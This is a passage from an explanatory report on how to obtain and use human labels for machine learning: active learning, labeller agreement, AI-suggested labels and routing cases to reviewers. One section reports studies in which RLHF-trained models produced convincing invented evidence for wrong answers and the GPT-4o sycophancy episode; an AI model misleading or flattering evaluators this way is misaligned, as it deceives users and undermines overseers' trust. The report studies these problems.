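A language model can also replace the human labeller in the loop. In *Next Generation Active Learning*, Qi, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine the answers of five small language models, using 50 labelled examples to learn how to weigh them. When the combined label differs from the classifier's own prediction, they give that example less weight in training, because such labels are more often wrong. They report results comparable to training with human labels on four public datasets. However, language models may have been trained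 on such datasets, which would make them seem better at labelling than they are on new material. Hakimi and colleagues collected fresh comments partly to reduce this risk.

### Choosing ads for experts to label

Google's experience with unsafe advertisements is much more favourable to active learning. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) describe how their team at Google Ads trained language models to recognise content that breaks Google's policies, such as clickbait. Fewer than 1% of the ads in live traffic are clickbait, and deciding whether an ad breaks a policy often takes an expert.

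Their loop begins with an untrained model, given only a description of clickbait and perhaps a few examples. It labels a very large number of ads. The software then clusters similar ads, handling those labelled "clickbait" and those labelled "benign" separately. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model probably can't distinguish the two reliably, so the software takes pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels from there and sends them to experts. If there are more pairs than the experts can handle, it prioritises those that cover more of the pool. The team uses some of the experts' answers to train the model and the rest to test it, then starts the next round.

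Krause and Chang compared this with training on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. They measured each model's agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which uses the same scale. For a model with 3.25 billion parameters, using 250 to 450 expert labels raised kappa from 0.36 to 0.56 on an easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one. A model with 1.8 billion parameters also needed far fewer labels but barely improved, going from 0.24 to 0.25 on the easier task and staying at 0.13 on the harder one.

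However, the experiment changed both which ads people labelled and who labelled them. The experts agreed with one another at about 0.8, while the crowd's labels agreed with the experts' at only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. Krause and Chang say their method needs labels with a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably. No group of experts labelled randomly drawn ads, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from selection. The test labels also came from the selected ads, which resemble the new model's training data more than they resemble the crowd-labelled data.

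Selection probably did matter, because the target is rare. A random sample of 450 ads from live traffic would contain about four examples of clickbait, too few to learn from. In the experts' final sets, about 40% of the ads were examples of the content the team was looking for, or about 180 in a set of 450.

### Screening papers for a systematic review

A systematic review gathers all the existing research on a question. Researchers search databases with broad terms, get thousands of records, and read every title and abstract to find the few that are relevant. Active learning is regularly used for this screening, in a slightly different form. Screeners want to find the relevant papers more than they want to train a good classifier, so the software usually shows them the record it ranks as most likely to be relevant. They accept or reject it, the model retrains, and the software reorders the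 rest.

In *Performance of active learning models for screening prioritization in systematic reviews*, Ferdinands, Schram and colleagues (2023) simulated active learning on six completed reviews, in which 0.8% to 5.4% of the records were relevant. They ran each of seven models 15 times per review, starting each run with one relevant and one irrelevant record. They used the same 15 starting pairs for every model so that the choice of starting records wouldn't favor any of them.

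All seven found relevant papers faster than reading in random order. Ferdinands and colleagues measured the benefit by "work saved over sampling", the share of all records that people are spared from reading, compared with random order, when they stop at 95% of the relevant ones. The saving ranged from 64% to 92%. In a set of 5,000 records, someone reading in random order would need to read about 4,750 to reach 95%. A saving of 64% reduces this to about 1,550, and a saving of 92% reduces it to about 150.

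The last few relevant papers are harder to find. The curves rose steeply at first and then flattened, because some relevant papers don't look like the others. Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, ran 35,000 simulations on five reviews to measure what share of the records had to be read to find every relevant study. The average ranged from 2.9% in one review to 76.9% in another. In the worst run it was 94.5%, which would have saved almost no reading.

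Nobody doing a real review knows when the last relevant paper has appeared, so people need a rule for stopping. Kempny and colleagues tested three:

- Stop after finding as many relevant papers as a random sample predicts. This worked reliably in only 2% of simulations. In 58% it missed at least one paper, and in most of the others the prediction was too high, so the rule would never have told anyone to stop.
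- Stop after a long run of irrelevant records. The run needed to avoid missing anything averaged 2% of all the records in one review and 31% in another.
- Stop after reading a fixed share of the records. No share short of nearly all of them would have been safe for every review.

They also describe a real case from 2024, in which Adamse and colleagues stopped after 100 irrelevant records in a row, having screened 2,908 of 35,353. A later check of the included papers' reference lists found relevant studies among the unread records.

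Some teams combine several safeguards. Two people screened the records for *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review and database of the risks that earlier work had attributed to AI. They worked independently and used active learning, starting with a random set. Before ending the next phase, they had to meet conditions that included screening more than 10% of all records and at least twice as many records as they estimated were relevant. They then continued with a different model, since it might rank highly some papers that the first had placed near the bottom. These safeguards make it less likely that reviewers will miss a relevant paper, but they use up some of the time saved.

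### What practitioners report

Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 people who work on language processing, mostly in universities. Of these, 63 (44%) had used active learning, compared with 20% of respondents in a similar survey in 2009. The figures aren't directly comparable, partly because Romberg and colleagues personally invited about 600 people who had written papers on active learning.

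Among respondents who had chosen other methods, 49% said they lacked the expertise for active learning and 37% expected it to take too much work to set up. A quarter had never heard of it, and only 14% doubted that it worked.

The survey also covers 33 projects since 2020 in which people did the labelling. Their teams rated 91% of the projects as successful but considered active learning effective in only 67%, so some projects succeeded without much help from it. Respondents most often blamed disappointing results from active learning on unsuitable tools, the effort of setting it up, and poor model performance. Even so, 28 of the 33 would use it again.

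These are opinions, and a team can't know how many labels it saved unless it also trained a model on random items. Teams seldom waited for that evidence before they stopped labeling, and the most common reason for stopping was that the budget had run out. Waiting for the model to retrain was less of an obstacle than it might seem, since more than half of the respondents would accept a one-day delay between batches.

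### When active learning is worth trying

The TikTok result probably differs from the other two cases largely because of how rare the target was in the pool. GPT-5.2 found 5,651 hostile comments among those about immigration. If the filter missed none, hostile comments made up about 2% of the original 277,902. A random sample of 530 from that collection would contain about 11 of them, while a random sample of 530 from the filtered and enriched pool contained about 120. The filter had therefore already achieved most of the increase in the share of hostile comments that the query strategies could have produced.

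A simple filter followed by random sampling is therefore a serious alternative to active learning. Its weakness is that nobody labels what it discards. Hakimi and colleagues checked 500 of the discarded comments with GPT-5.2, which found none about immigration. But finding none in a sample of 500 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or about 1,500 of the roughly 252,000 discarded comments. Those might well be the comments with unusual wording that would be most useful for training a classifier.

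The savings also depend on the price of a label. When a label costs eight cents, even a large reduction in the number of labels saves less than a day of a developer's pay. Active learning can save more when the labeller is a policy expert or a medical specialist and a language model's labels aren't good enough to replace theirs.

Searching the claims office's archive for staged accidents would meet all the conditions that favour active learning. Staged accidents are so rare that 1,000 random claims would contain about five, only a fraud investigator can label them with any confidence, and nobody has filtered the archive. For its ordinary "pay" or "refuse" model, however, the office should start with random claims if both answers are common and clerks can label claims quickly. It should then add a query strategy only if a small trial shows a gain.

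## Getting labels that are the labeller's own judgement

The claims office could choose the right claims to label and still train a poor model because the labels are bad. A clerk may misread the question, click through the batch without reading it, copy a suggestion or paste the claim into a chatbot, and the resulting labels will look the same in the database as careful ones. Most of the usual checks compare labellers' answers with one another, so they work only if the labellers answered independently.

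### Writing the question

Each question should cover only one judgement. "Should we pay this claim?" combines at least three: whether the policy was in force, whether it covers this kind of damage, and whether the evidence supports the amount. If two clerks answer differently, nobody can tell which of these they disagree about. Hakimi and colleagues split their question about TikTok comments in two. Labellers agreed more on whether a comment referred to immigrants (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57 to 0.59) than on whether it portrayed them negatively (0.43 to 0.49), so the guidance on the second question was what needed improving.

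*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people who rate a language model's stock greeting or routine factual reply may have no real preference. The paper concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which such ratings guide the model's training. In PRISM, one set of ratings, identical content received scores across the entire scale. Asking the same people again later would show which ratings are unstable, and varying the order of the options would show how much the order affects their answers.

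### Measuring agreement

To measure agreement, a team gives the same items to several people who can't see one another's answers. In the TikTok study, all six people labelled the first 250 comments, and three people labelled each of the next 950.

The plain percentage of matching answers is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two clerks decide the same 100 claims.

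| | Second clerk pays | Second clerk refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clerk pays | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| First clerk refuses | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

They agree on 88 claims. But two clerks who each paid 86% of claims at random would agree on 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14, or 76%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.50

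If each clerk had refused half the claims and they had still agreed on 88% of them, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. It is therefore hard to compare kappa between a task with a rare class and a balanced task.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Here it is 1 − 0.12/0.24, which is also 0.50. Alpha uses everyone's pooled answers to calculate the disagreement expected by chance, so it also works with more than two labellers and when some people skip items.

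Many teams don't report either figure. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which reported no agreement statistics in their methods sections.

High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, because clerks who learned the same mistaken rule will agree with one another. Working conditions could also bias everyone's answers in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that raters under sustained strain may favour answers that differ from clinical best practice, though it is unknown how long such an effect would last through successive stages of training.

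An outside judge can provide a better check. In the TikTok study, an expert relabelled 120 of the test comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of these comments, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. The expert's kappa with individual crowd workers averaged 0.65, compared with 0.47 between the workers themselves. This is good evidence that the majority votes were usable as test labels, at least by that expert's standard.

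### Weighting labellers by reliability

A majority vote gives a careless labeller as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979) devised a way to estimate each labeller's reliability without an answer key:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as its provisional answer.
2. Compare each labeller with the provisional answers, and estimate how often that person gives each label when a given answer is correct. A clerk might be right on 95% of claims that the office should pay but on only 60% of those it should refuse. Estimate how common each correct answer is, too.
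3. Use these rates to calculate the probability of each answer on every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of the majority votes, until the numbers stop changing.

As an example of step 3, suppose one clerk is right 95% of the time on both kinds of claim, and two others are right 70% of the time. The more reliable clerk says "refuse" and the other two say "pay". If "refuse" is correct, the chance of these three answers is 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0855. If "pay" is correct, it is 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.0245. When half of all claims deserve refusal, the probability that this one does is 0.0855 / (0.0855 + 0.0245), or 78%, so the reliable clerk outweighs the other two. When only one claim in five deserves refusal, the probability falls to 47%.

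Hakimi and colleagues used the method to check whether their results depended on majority voting. The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's large label set kept their advantage.

The method assumes that every item has one correct answer and that labellers make mistakes independently. When several labellers make the same mistake, it therefore treats their agreement as evidence that they are reliable.

### Test items with known answers

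Teams often mix in unmarked test items whose answers they already know. Ten such claims are enough to catch a clerk who guesses, since picking "pay" or "refuse" at random would get nine or more right only 1% of the time. But they measure skill poorly, because a clerk who is right on 75% of claims would still get nine or more right 24% of the time.

Easy test questions can also miss people who copy a model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked people to label quotes by theme and hid two test questions among each person's 20 quotes. In their main dataset, they used only test questions on which 13 or 14 of 15 earlier labellers had agreed. People failed 11.6% of the test questions, and those who saw a language model's suggestions did no worse than the rest. But if the suggestions on such easy quotes were right, someone who copied every one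 would have passed, because copying shows up only where the suggestion is wrong.

### When people have good reasons to differ

A clerk who misreads the date of a leak has made an error, but two clerks who disagree about whether a two-day leak counts as "sudden damage" may both have a defensible reading of the policy. Gruber and colleagues argue that most work treats disagreement as all error or all legitimate, when the same dataset usually contains both. They also point out that people reason circularly, taking disagreement as a sign that a task is subjective and then using its subjectivity to explain the disagreement.

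In one approach they cite, Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2024) collect an explanation with each label and have people judge in a second round whether the label is valid. A label that nobody can defend is probably an error. The office could also define "sudden", which makes sense if it must treat claimants alike, but a researcher studying how people interpret the word would want to keep the differing labels.

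Active learning makes the problem worse because people often disagree about the same items the model is uncertain about. Suppose clerks split 70 to 30 on a tenth of the claims in the pool and agree on the rest. If one clerk labels each claim, 3% of the labels in a random batch will reflect the minority view. If the query strategy fills half the batch with contested claims, 15% will. Taking the majority of three clerks only reduces the share of contested claims that get the minority label from 30% to 22%.

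When labellers disagree for legitimate reasons, Gruber and colleagues recommend training and testing on the distribution of their answers. The office would record "70% refuse" instead of a single label. The choice of labellers then matters too. Gruber and colleagues describe work by Wang and Plank (2023), whose model chooses the item and the labeller together, and by van der Meer and colleagues (2024), who select labellers to represent a range of views. They note that both approaches treat all variation as legitimate, so careless answers can be mistaken for minority opinions.

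### Labels filled in by a model

Many labelling tools show a model's answer and ask the person to confirm or change it. Schroeder and colleagues tested this on 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each quote, using a list of 20 themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". One group saw no suggestions. The others saw GPT-4's labels in a list under the quote, in the same list marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted answers on the form. The full study, which included a second dataset and a second model, involved 410 people and over 7,000 annotations.

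| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4 labels that at least three of five people also gave | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4 labels that all five people also gave | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The last figure comes from the group that saw a plain list. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Highlighting the answers on the form produced the highest share of unanimous labels, at 38%.

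People also followed Llama 3.1 when they saw its suggestions instead. Its F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the test labels came from people who had seen its answers. Suggestions also changed how often people found a theme. By majority vote, unaided labellers found "basing decisions on data" in 4 quotes, while those who saw GPT-4's list found it in 19. People with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers, so a labeller's confidence doesn't show that the judgement was their own.

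Some of the change could be improvement, since the themes are open to interpretation and the unaided majority may have missed some of them. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent answer key to check this. They also tested crowd workers, and experts might be harder to sway.

The suggestions didn't save time, although the comparison is imperfect because people who saw them also had to rate their helpfulness. In other studies cited by Schroeder and colleagues, users took longer to label text with AI support (Overney and colleagues, 2024), and AI made programmers more productive but somewhat lowered the quality of their work (Bughin, 2024). None of these studies shows that AI saved time without reducing quality. Suggestions can improve quality, as they did for Google's video moderators, and they seem most likely to save time when an answer is slow to produce but quick to check, as with a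 transcript. A team can test whether suggestions help by randomly assigning labellers to work with or without them, timing both groups, and scoring both groups' labels against those of experts who saw no suggestions.

### Testing a model on labels it suggested

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 items wrong, and labellers who see its answers correct 40 of those errors and change nothing else. The other 60 errors remain in the labels. The model therefore matches 960 labels and scores 96%, although its true accuracy is 90%.

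These labels can also make a better model look worse. Suppose a rival model is right on 950 of the 1,000 items, and none of its 50 errors falls on the 60 mislabelled ones. It will be marked wrong on those 60 items as well as on its 50 errors, so it will score 89%. A team that trusts the labels will keep the less accurate model.

Retraining doesn't reliably fix this. A new model that reproduced every label would score 100% against those labels and be right on 94% of items. If labellers caught errors at random, another round of review would remove 40% of the remaining 60 errors. But labellers have already accepted those errors once, so those errors are probably harder to spot, and a second round may remove far fewer.

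The way to get labellers' own judgement is to have them label a random test sample without seeing any model's answers. About 400 items are enough to distinguish 90% accuracy from 96%.

### Labellers who use a language model

Hiding the suggestions doesn't help if labellers get their own from a chatbot. Some scientific peer reviewers do hand over their judgement in this way, though that doesn't show how common it is among labellers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) reports that a detector classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, a large AI conference, as AI-generated. ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models. ICML 2026, another large conference, used watermarked papers to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to, and flagged about 1% of all reviews. The true number may be higher, since a watermark catches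 only some kinds of use.

AI-generated judgements are also less independent than human ones. In the same study, AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. If two of three clerks paste every claim into the same language model and get the same answers, their kappa will be 1 and they will win every majority vote. The Dawid–Skene method will rate them as perfect and the clerk who reads the claims as less reliable. A better way to find clerks who rely on a model is to include test claims that careful people get right and common language models get wrong.

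### Choices between two answers

People who choose the better of two answers may not have a firm view to report. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI responses and then justify their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped-in response as accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

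This small, single-author study shows that a plausible explanation written after a choice is weak evidence that the choice was considered. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, and ordinary labelling tools don't swap people's answers.

Wu also tested the effect of wrong preference labels. Reversing a random 10% of them lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which few teams would notice. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in quality nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest difference left it mostly intact. Strategies that select near-ties for labelling, such as Zhao and Jun's, therefore depend heavily on careful answers.

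### Evaluators misled in feedback training

RLHF pushes a language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, so if people approve of convincing wrong answers, training may produce more of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this with two small models of the time. One answered questions about long passages and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computing students had ten minutes to judge each program.

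| Task | Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Model of verdicts on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages | Model of general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose. Trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and supported them with more convincing invented evidence. Wrong programs passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors.

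A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the cause. They examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passages. The language model saw only the start of each one, and in 86–88% of cases that part didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

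Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues' evaluators did approve more wrong answers, so the finding that people are vulnerable to such answers stands. But it is now doubtful that a normal training process would have produced those answers. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

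A related problem occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which probably contributed to this behaviour. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a trial liked the model, and the company released it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

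Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how a slight preference for agreement can grow. In the standard model of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training. Agreement with users' false beliefs increases when answers that agree with those beliefs have a higher average e^(βr) than answers that correct them.

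Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time before training, and labellers prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that preference gives agreeing answers a reward about 0.41 higher than correcting answers. If every agreeing answer gets the same reward, and so does every correcting answer, each unit of training strength β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The model will then agree 27% of the time at β = 1, 56% at β = 4 and 94% at β = 10. If it almost never agreed with the belief before training, moderate training would change little.

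Adding more labellers doesn't remove a bias they share. If each of five people independently has a 60% chance of preferring the agreeing answer, the majority will prefer it 68% of the time, so training on majority votes would strengthen the bias. Shapira and colleagues instead derive a penalty for agreement, which they subtract from the reward to stop training from making the model more sycophantic.

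## Deciding which live cases go to a person

A model trained on careful labels will still get some live claims wrong. The claims office's staff can review 1,000 of the 10,000 claims that arrive each day, so the office needs a rule for choosing them. The best claims to review are those where a person is likely to correct a wrong decision. These are not always the most useful claims for training the model, or even the ones with the least certain predictions, since a review helps little when competent clerks disagree about the claim.

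### A threshold for deferral

The basic rule is to defer a case when letting the model's answer stand would cost more, on average, than having someone review it:

q × L > r + h × L

q is the probability that the model's answer is wrong, L is the cost of a wrong decision, r is the cost of a review, and h is the probability that the decision is still wrong after review. The left side is the expected cost of the model's error. The right side is the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's error.

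Suppose a review costs the office $5 and a wrong decision costs it $200. If reviewers never made mistakes, h would be zero, and the office should defer every claim where the automated decision has more than a 2.5% chance (5/200) of being wrong. This special case is called Chow's rule, after the researcher who derived it for machines that read printed characters. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites Chow as the origin of the optimal rule for declining to answer.

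Real reviewers miss some errors and spoil some right answers. If c is their catch rate and f their false override rate, then h = q(1 − c) + (1 − q)f, and the rule becomes:

q > (r/L + f) / (c + f)

With a catch rate of 80% and a false override rate of 2%, the threshold rises from 2.5% to 5.5%. The office should then defer claims on which the model is less than 94.5% confident, provided its confidence is well calibrated. The threshold also depends on the cost of an error. It falls to 2.7% for a $2,000 error and rises to about 15% for a $50 error, so a single cut-off for all claims wastes reviews on small ones.

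Even if reviews were free, the threshold for review would be a 2.4% chance that the claim is wrong. Below that, clerks with these rates would introduce more errors than they fixed.

### What routing by confidence gains

Suppose 300 of the day's 500 errors are among the 1,000 claims with the lowest confidence. The table compares reviewing those claims with reviewing a random 1,000 or all 10,000, assuming the same catch rate and false override rate in each case.

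| | Least confident 1,000 | Random 1,000 | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among the reviewed claims | 300 | 50 | 500 |
| Errors fixed | 240 | 40 | 400 |
| Right answers spoiled | 14 | 19 | 190 |
| Errors left in the day's 10,000 claims | 274 (2.7%) | 479 (4.8%) | 290 (2.9%) |

Reviewing the tenth of claims with the lowest confidence scores removes 226 errors, while reviewing a random tenth removes 21. Reviewing every claim takes ten times the work and leaves 16 more errors than reviewing only the lowest-scoring tenth. This is because only 2.2% of the other 9,000 claims are wrong, and clerks introduce more errors than they fix when the error rate is below 2.4%.

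The last column may be too pessimistic, since clerks probably overturn fewer correct answers on easy claims. If their false override rate on the 9,000 easy claims were 1%, reviewing those claims would remove 72 errors, or one for every 125 reviews. Preventing each $200 mistake would then cost $625 in review work.

Some experimental evidence supports leaving confident cases to the model. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy they derived automates the cases where the AI is confident. Breast-screening trials have used a related rule, in which an AI risk score affects how many radiologists read a scan.

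Routing also limits what better reviewing can achieve. Even if the clerks made no mistakes on their 1,000 claims, 200 errors would still go out in the claims nobody reviewed.

### Learning where the reviewer does better

The calculation above uses the same catch rate for every claim. In practice, clerks may be very good at noticing that the model has misread an exclusion in the policy, but no better than the model at judging whether a repair bill is too high. In learning to defer, the system estimates which cases a particular reviewer is likely to handle better than the model would, and sends those to the reviewer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) attributes the foundational versions to Madras and colleagues (2018) and to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who trained the predictor and the deferral rule together.

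A simpler version trains a second model to predict when the person will be wrong, and compares that prediction with the classifier's confidence. Suppose the classifier has an 80% chance of being right on one claim and the clerk 70%, while on a second claim the classifier has a 93% chance and the clerk 99%. A plain confidence threshold would send the clerk the first claim before the second. A system that compares the two chances would let the classifier decide the first claim and send the clerk the second. To train the second model, the office needs past claims with both a reliable answer and the clerk's own decision, and it may need new examples when the staff change.

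These methods usually assume that a reviewer's accuracy doesn't depend on which other cases are in the queue. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Too Much of the Same*. They first showed that deferral can send reviewers disproportionately many cases of one kind. In a set of chest X-rays where the rarer class made up about 3% of the training data, three deferral methods set to send 10% of all scans to a reviewer sent 38% to 48% of the rare ones. This may be reasonable, since a model trained on few examples of a class may well be unreliable on it.

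They then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies each as "smooth" or "non-smooth", without telling them how many of each to expect. Average accuracy was 75% for people whose images were evenly split, and 65% or 66% for those who saw a 90:10 split in either direction. People did worse on whichever class was more common. Those who saw mostly smooth galaxies recognised 62% of them, compared with 72% in the balanced group, but they recognised 86% of the non-smooth ones. People in the uneven groups were more likely to be wrong when they switched answers after a long run of identical ones. Pesenti and colleagues suggest, as an exploratory explanation, that people expected a more even mix and adjusted their answers to fit.

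The participants were crowd workers who got no feedback, so experienced clerks might adapt better. Still, the office should measure its clerks' catch rate on the claims they receive, because a rate of 80% on random claims may not hold in a queue where nearly a third of the model's answers are wrong.

### Checking the confidence scores

An office that always reviews the 1,000 claims the model is least confident about only needs the model to rank claims in roughly the right order, but to use the cost formula it also needs the model's probabilities to be accurate. It can check both by taking a random sample of claims, having people decide them independently, grouping them by the model's confidence, and comparing the errors the model predicted with the errors people found. Here is what a sample of 2,000 claims might show.

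| Model's confidence | Claims | Average confidence | Errors expected | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 200 | 71% | 58 | 60 |
| 80–95% | 300 | 90% | 30 | 12 |
| 95–99% | 500 | 97% | 15 | 8 |
| Above 99% | 1,000 | 99.5% | 5 | 20 |
| All | 2,000 | 94.6% | 108 | 100 |

The bottom row looks fine because the model is too cautious in the middle and too confident at the top. Claims above 99% confidence are wrong four times as often as the model predicts, and slightly more often than claims in the band below. Between 80% and 95%, the model predicts that 10% of its answers are wrong, so the formula would defer nearly all of them. Only 4% were wrong, which is under the 5.5% threshold, so the office would pay for up to 1,500 reviews a day that cost more than they save.

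The usual remedy is to replace the model's probabilities with the error rates found in the sample. But with 12 errors in 300 claims, the true rate in that band could be anywhere from about 2% to 7%, so the office should check more claims there before moving the threshold.

Language models need this check as much as other classifiers do. A common way to get a confidence score from one is to ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. Saketos and colleagues did this with two small open-weight models, taking 20 answers to each medical exam question. When all 20 agreed, the answer was right only 79% of the time for one model and 68% for the other. Their best method learned the true accuracy from expert reviews. On this dataset, a deferral rule that instead treated the share of matching answers as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much excess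 cost, meaning cost above that of the best possible rule.

A threshold that suits one set-up may also fail on another. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister by topic, using eight versions of the prompt. Accuracy against human coding was between 68.2% and 70.3% with every version, but a rule that flagged any answer scoring below 0.99 would have sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of the answers to a person, depending on the prompt. With the default prompt, the rule flagged 36% of answers, and 83.6% of the unflagged ones were right. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, it flagged 0.9%, and only 68.7% of the unflagged ones were right. Part of the problem may be that the software sometimes read the score from a point before the final answer, but an office could easily make the same mistake.

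Comparing the eight versions with one another would also have missed the 191 questions where all eight gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one.

### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

Chatrath and colleagues measured how much review different AI agents would need on the same work. Sixteen systems answered audit questions about 750 patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence percentage. On half of the cases, the researchers chose the confidence threshold that needed the least review while aiming for a final accuracy of 81%. They then tested that threshold on the other half, requiring 95% confidence that final accuracy was at least 76%. The table gives the results for five of the systems.

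| System | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to review | Estimated final accuracy | Reviewer accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more review because its stated confidence is a poorer guide to its errors. Given one right and one wrong verdict, GPT-5.4 was more confident in the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 68% for Sonnet 5 and 50% by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, so no threshold could separate its verdicts finely enough, and it met the target only when every case went to a person.

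The amount of review at a single target is a rough measure, because systems with few distinct confidence values often overshoot the target. A more serious limitation is that no clinician reviewed any cases, so the final accuracies assume that reviewers get 90% of deferred cases right, whichever cases they receive. The last column gives the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still pass, which for GPT-5.6 Luna is barely below 90%.

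Even on this assumption, many errors never reach a reviewer. The figures imply that about 16% of the verdicts Sonnet 5 kept were wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for a 76% target, but few hospitals would accept it.

Simple rules can automate far fewer tasks under stricter targets. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies systems in which a verifier scores AI-generated answers before release. Rules that released answers after consistently high scores either exceeded a 5% error limit or automated at most 1.30% of tasks. Cho and Sun instead have experts judge selected outputs before deployment and use those judgements to set the threshold and the number of attempts.

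### When the queue outgrows the staff

A threshold can send the clerks more claims than they have time to review. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) states the condition for keeping up as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is now the time each one needs (not the cost of an error), and C is the reviewers' available time. Suppose the clerks have just enough time to spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 claims a day. After a hailstorm, 2,000 claims a day might fall below the threshold. Either 1,000 of them wait, with another 1,000 joining them the next day, or the clerks spend only five minutes on each claim.

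Naito's paper is theoretical, but it cites evidence that when promotions left patent examiners less time per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. A similar drop in the clerks' catch rate would undo part of the gain from routing, even though the office's records would still show that a person had reviewed every deferred claim.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, argue that fixed thresholds are inefficient when the numbers of cases and reviewers both vary. Facebook, their example of scale, reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or 4 million posts per reviewer a month. Their rule sends a post to a person only if the expected harm of relying on the model outweighs the delay the post would cause. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already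 waiting. Saketos and colleagues reach a similar result. In their model, the penalty for deferring a case includes the extra waiting it causes, so the best rule defers fewer cases as the queue grows.

This uses the staff's time well, but a claimant's chance of a review then depends on how busy the office is. The office could instead bring in more clerks or let low-value claims wait. It should at least record when it changes the threshold, or it won't know whether a rise in errors came from the model or from the reduced review.

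### What the queue cannot show

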